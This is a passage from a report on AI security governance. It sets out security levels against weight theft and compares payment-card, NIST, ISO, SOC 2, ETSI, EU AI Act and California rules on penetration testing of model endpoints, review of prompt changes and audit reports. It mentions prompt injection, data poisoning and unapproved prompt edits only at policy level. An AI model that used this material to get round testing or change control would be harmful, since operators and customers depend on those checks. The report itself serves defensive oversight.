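The argument is convincing for SL5. It is weaker for SL4, the level on Anthropic's list for the industry, because RAND did not call that level impossible. SL4 is expensive. RAND says it may require changes to how companies set up data centres, and it relies on confidential computing, which was immature in 2024. But a company that cites difficulty and cost rather than impossibility should say which SL4 measures it has adopted and which it has decided against.

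Anthropic's 2025 reason for leaving states out also needs rechecking for newer models. A government with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a chatbot's help with biology, but it might gain more from a model that quickly finds unknown software flaws, even if it already employs skilled hackers. It would then have more reason to steal the model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for protecting against states. It is meant to reach RAND's top level while letting researchers stay productive. Until a company can show that it meets such a standard, its customers and regulators should assume that a capable state could steal the weights if it made that a priority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are voluntary, apart from the legal duties on weight security covered in the next section.

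## What standards, laws and company frameworks require

The payment card industry sets the firmest deadlines for penetration tests, but its rules cover card data, not AI. The main AI rules cover models and prompts directly but set no testing interval. A company with an assistant in production therefore has to decide how often to test it and which changes should trigger an earlier test.

### General security standards

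The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) covers organisations that handle payment card data. Card brands and the banks that process card payments decide who has to comply. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the council opened it for comments.

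Three other standards apply more widely. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and many private companies also use it. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls.

| Standard | When to run a penetration test | How to control changes |
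|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Every 12 months and after any significant change (11.4.2, 11.4.3) | Record, assess, approve and test every production change, with a way back (6.5.1); separate the roles involved (6.5.4) |
| SP 800-53 | As often as the organisation decides (CA-8); NIST's baselines include this control only for high-impact systems | Review and approve changes (CM-3); analyse their security impact first (CM-4) |
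| ISO/IEC 27001 | No interval; security testing during development and acceptance (A.8.29) | Follow change-management procedures (A.8.32) |
| SOC 2 | No interval; penetration testing is one example of how managers can check their controls (CC4.1) | Authorise, test and approve changes (CC8.1) |

Only PCI DSS specifies how many months may pass between tests. It also requires a repeat test after the company fixes a flaw, and vulnerability scans every three months. The testers may be employees if they are independent of the people who run the system. Under the other three standards, a company largely sets its own timetable, and an assessor checks whether it kept to that timetable.

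PCI DSS has stricter rules on changes than on testing, because its change rules apply to changes of any size. Every change to production needs a written reason, a note of its effect on security, an authorised person's approval, a test, and a procedure for returning to a secure state. Different people must develop and release changes, and the PCI Security Standards Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something. In February 2025, an xAI employee edited Grok's prompt without asking anyone, which would have broken these rules in a payment system.

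PCI DSS also requires a company that hosts many customers' card systems to support their penetration tests, either by giving them prompt access or by supplying evidence that someone has tested the infrastructure they rent. The evidence may be redacted, but it must prove that the test met the standard. This requirement became mandatory on 31 March 2025. The council reasons that a ban on testing would leave customers open to attack. A model provider that handles no card data has no such duty, so the railway would have to negotiate similar terms in its contract.

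### Standards written for AI

The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. This standard builds on the British code and on guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by the British trade association techUK. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. Companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a contract or a law obliges them to.

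ETSI writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. For a model endpoint, the two words divide the work like this:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment; rerun evaluations on any released model the company intends to use | Use independent testers; treat a major update as a new model and test it again |
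| Changes | Review the risks when a setting is added or updated; keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts; tell users before updating a model | Log changes to system prompts; offer previews and dated versions of an API |
| Recovery | Write and test a recovery plan | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs; watch for gradual changes in behaviour |

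Several controls that would have shortened the failures at xAI and OpenAI are only recommendations. A company could meet every requirement without ever reading its logs. It is less clear whether a company must record changes to its prompts. ETSI only recommends a log of these changes, but it requires an audit trail that covers the management of prompts over their lifetime, and an assessor could reasonably expect that trail to include edits.

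ETSI assigns most of these duties to "developers", meaning anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and "system operators", meaning anyone who deploys one. The railway does not train a model, but it writes the prompt, connects the tools and runs the app, so it would probably have both sets of duties.

American guidance is less advanced. NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt selected controls from SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses, including assistants based on language models, agents, and the work of AI developers. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with a presidential order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage.

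By that date the page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft from January 2026. The draft, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, not chat assistants. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. It has also said that organisations may use whichever suggestions apply to them. For now, a contract that tells a supplier to "follow the NIST overlays" therefore requires very little.

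NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to the National Law Review, the profile's practical consequences include more frequent triggers for reviewing policies and risk limits. These triggers would not set a schedule for testing the system.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The duty applies from December 2027. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, while the railway's refund assistant probably is not. The provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, but the Act sets no interval for security tests after that.

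Article 55 of the EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must carry out adversarial testing and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so the security of model weights is a legal matter in Europe. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

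The code also requires signatories to name the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. This requirement is relevant to standards such as Anthropic's ASL-3, which excluded employees with standing access to the weights from the attackers it covered. Regulators can also ask for details that a framework leaves out, and in August 2026 the European Commission requested information about developers' security practices.

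California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish their frameworks, which must cover models used only inside the company and describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

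SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but California's privacy regulations require yearly cybersecurity audits of companies whose use of personal data poses a significant risk. The auditor has to consider penetration testing where it is relevant. These regulations cover a company's systems in general, so an auditor could spend little time on its AI assistant.

### What the companies promise

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, so the wording of those promises matters. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

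The governance results are the most relevant to change control. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether staff follow a procedure for changing production. Most frameworks describe major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

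The scores have limits. SaferAI staff helped write the model framework behind the criteria, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company with a good audit department that it never mentions would score zero. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

These frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so they contain little about ordinary endpoint security. Anthropic made its promise about prompt changes separately, after the Claude Code complaints. xAI's framework has no rule on who may change a prompt. McKinsey, which does not develop frontier models, more plainly promises regular penetration tests, although CodeWall says such tests missed the flaw in Lilli.

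SB 53 may unintentionally encourage vague frameworks. Anyone with the test dates can prove that a company broke a promise to run a penetration test every six months, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate". The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

### Does a new model, prompt or tool count as a significant change?

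Under PCI DSS, a significant change requires a new penetration test. The PCI Security Standards Council lists six kinds of change that a company must at least consider:

- new hardware, software or network equipment
- replacements and major upgrades
- changes to how card data flows or where it is stored
- changes to the boundary of the protected systems
- changes to supporting infrastructure, such as logging
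- changes to outside suppliers or the services they provide

The company has to evaluate each change on this list and decide whether it counts, because a change's importance depends on how the company's systems fit together. The list does not mention models or prompts.

Suppose the railway handles card numbers itself and its refund tool returns money to passengers' cards, so that PCI DSS covers the assistant. The railway could argue either way about each of three common changes:

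| Change | Reasons to retest | Reasons not to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot | It interprets every message, so earlier results describe a different system; the supplier's service has changed | The railway's code, network and permissions are the same; the provider has already tested the snapshot |
| Edited system prompt | One sentence can change whom the assistant believes or what it reveals | No software or equipment has changed; most edits affect only the tone |
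| Added tool | The model can take a new action, and attackers may gain a new route in or out | The tool may already have passed a test of its own |

Adding a tool should nearly always count as a change that requires a new test, because the tool is new software and may change how card data flows. ETSI also requires companies to assess the risk of any permission they give an AI system on another system. An earlier test of the tool alone shows little about what happens when a model operates it. Even a tool that looks harmless, such as one that reads disruption notices from another website, can matter, because it may bring in the outside text that an attack like EchoLeak needs. The new test can be short, since it only has to cover the tool's permission checks, the text it returns and the routes by which data could leave.

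A new snapshot should count as a significant change to the model's behaviour but no change to the network, so the railway should repeat the attacks on the model but has no reason to test the gateway again. The word "major" is difficult to apply in both standards, where it describes upgrades in PCI DSS and updates in ETSI. The provider usually knows best how large an update is, but it can misjudge this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the railway should not rely on the provider's description.

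Prompt edits are the hardest changes to classify because they are frequent and vary so much. If the railway edits its prompt every week and every edit requires a new penetration test, it needs 52 tests a year. That gives little protection, because staff who face a full test for every minor edit will stop reporting their edits. If no edit requires a new test, protection is also weak, because the yearly test covers a prompt that was used for only one week.

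Schellman's *What is a Significant Change Within an Environment?* discusses similar questions about ordinary systems, such as whether a new logging configuration requires another penetration test. The firm concludes that a company can limit follow-up testing to the change and its impact. The impact of a prompt edit is hard to isolate because the model reads the whole prompt before every answer. The railway can therefore run a cheap, broad test after every edit and an expensive one only after some.

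The cheap test would replay saved attacks. If the railway has 40 and runs each 300 times, the 12,000 conversations would cost about $96, at 4,000 tokens each and an average price of $2 per million tokens. The railway would run the expensive test, with people who adapt their attacks, after any edit that changes what the assistant may do, whose claims it accepts or which data it handles. For example, adding the sentence "Take passengers at their word about their journeys" would require the expensive test, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

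PCI DSS's change control rules apply to a prompt edit whether or not it needs a penetration test, as long as the prompt counts as part of the system. The edit needs a reason, an approval, a test and a way to reverse it. A company could argue that text in a database is content and not a system component, but that argument would be weak for a prompt that controls a refund tool.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider can therefore avoid reassessment for expected updates by describing them in advance, along with the limits they must stay within. This suits a product that changes often, but the assessor has to judge a plan for versions that do not exist yet.

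The railway could borrow this method and write down beforehand which changes require which test. Otherwise, the manager who wants the change and has to pay for the test will decide, under a deadline, whether the change is significant.

### What an audit report shows

A company that cannot test its supplier usually asks for an audit report instead. Three details determine how useful that report is to someone who depends on a model endpoint.

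A SOC 2 Type 1 report describes a supplier's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report describes whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report for 2025 therefore does not cover a model that the supplier introduced in March 2026.

A company chooses which products and systems an audit covers, so a supplier may hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its offices and main website but not its chat assistant. The railway should check that the audit report names the endpoint, the prompt storage and the inference servers.

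The method matters because auditors usually look at samples. If a supplier made 1,000 production changes in a year and ten bypassed review, an auditor who picked 25 changes at random would have about a 78% chance of missing all ten. The real chance may be higher, because an employee who bypasses the procedure leaves no request form, so an auditor who samples request forms will never find the edit.

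PCI DSS avoids that mistake by having the assessor start from recent changes to the systems and trace each one back to its paperwork. An assessor who did this for Grok's prompt after 14 May 2025 would have found a change without proper approval, if the logs recorded it. The PCI Security Standards Council also instructs assessors to choose samples without influence from the company and to use different ones each year.

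Customers rarely see these details. Under PCI DSS, suppliers are expected to share a formal attestation of compliance but may keep the full report confidential. The attestation shows that an assessor was satisfied but omits the findings a customer would need to judge the work.

A penetration test that finds nothing deserves similar caution. According to the council's guidance, a test has no pass or fail, and an empty report usually reflects the tester's work rather than the system's security. That seems too harsh for a small, well-built service that several good teams have already tested, but it is a reasonable starting assumption for a new assistant with tools. If the railway receives an empty report, it should ask how many days the testers spent on the model and how they adapted their attacks.

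### The model the customer paid for

Zhou and colleagues checked seven groups of standards and regulations against six security goals. The groups included OWASP's list of risks for language models, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's guidance on AI risk, the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on generative AI. No group covered service integrity, the goal that customers get the model they ordered and pay the right price for it.

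Zhou and colleagues define the goal with two conditions that must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) is the distribution of answers the service gives, M\*(x) is the distribution the contracted model would give, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest distance the customer will accept. In the second, c is the amount billed, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service used, and π is the published price. The railway has trouble checking either condition because it has no copy of the model to compare with and cannot count the hidden reasoning tokens on its bill.

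Some frameworks have supply chain rules that cover malicious files, such as a model that someone has tampered with before the provider installs it. These rules do not cover a provider that serves a compressed or cheaper model under the same name. Gao and colleagues' audit of hosted Llama models found that services do deviate from the reference model, whatever the reason.

ETSI, which was not among the seven groups, goes slightly further by requiring developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, for model components that they hand to others. A bank that downloads a model can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the published one. The railway never receives a file, so a hash does not help it.

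Providers could, in principle, offer technical proof of what they are running. Zhou and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could attest to a server's software and model, or that the provider could produce a mathematical proof of the computation. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and neither is ready for large commercial services. Zhou and colleagues also propose logs that record which model, configuration and policy produced each answer. Customers and regulators could inspect these logs without seeing other people's data.

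For now, the railway has to rely on its contract. It can ask for a dated model version, notice before any change to the weights or the inference software, the version number in every response, and the right to see test evidence. It can also compare samples of answers month to month, although this misses some changes. Without notice from the provider, the railway does not know when to retest, so it cannot apply its own rule on significant changes.
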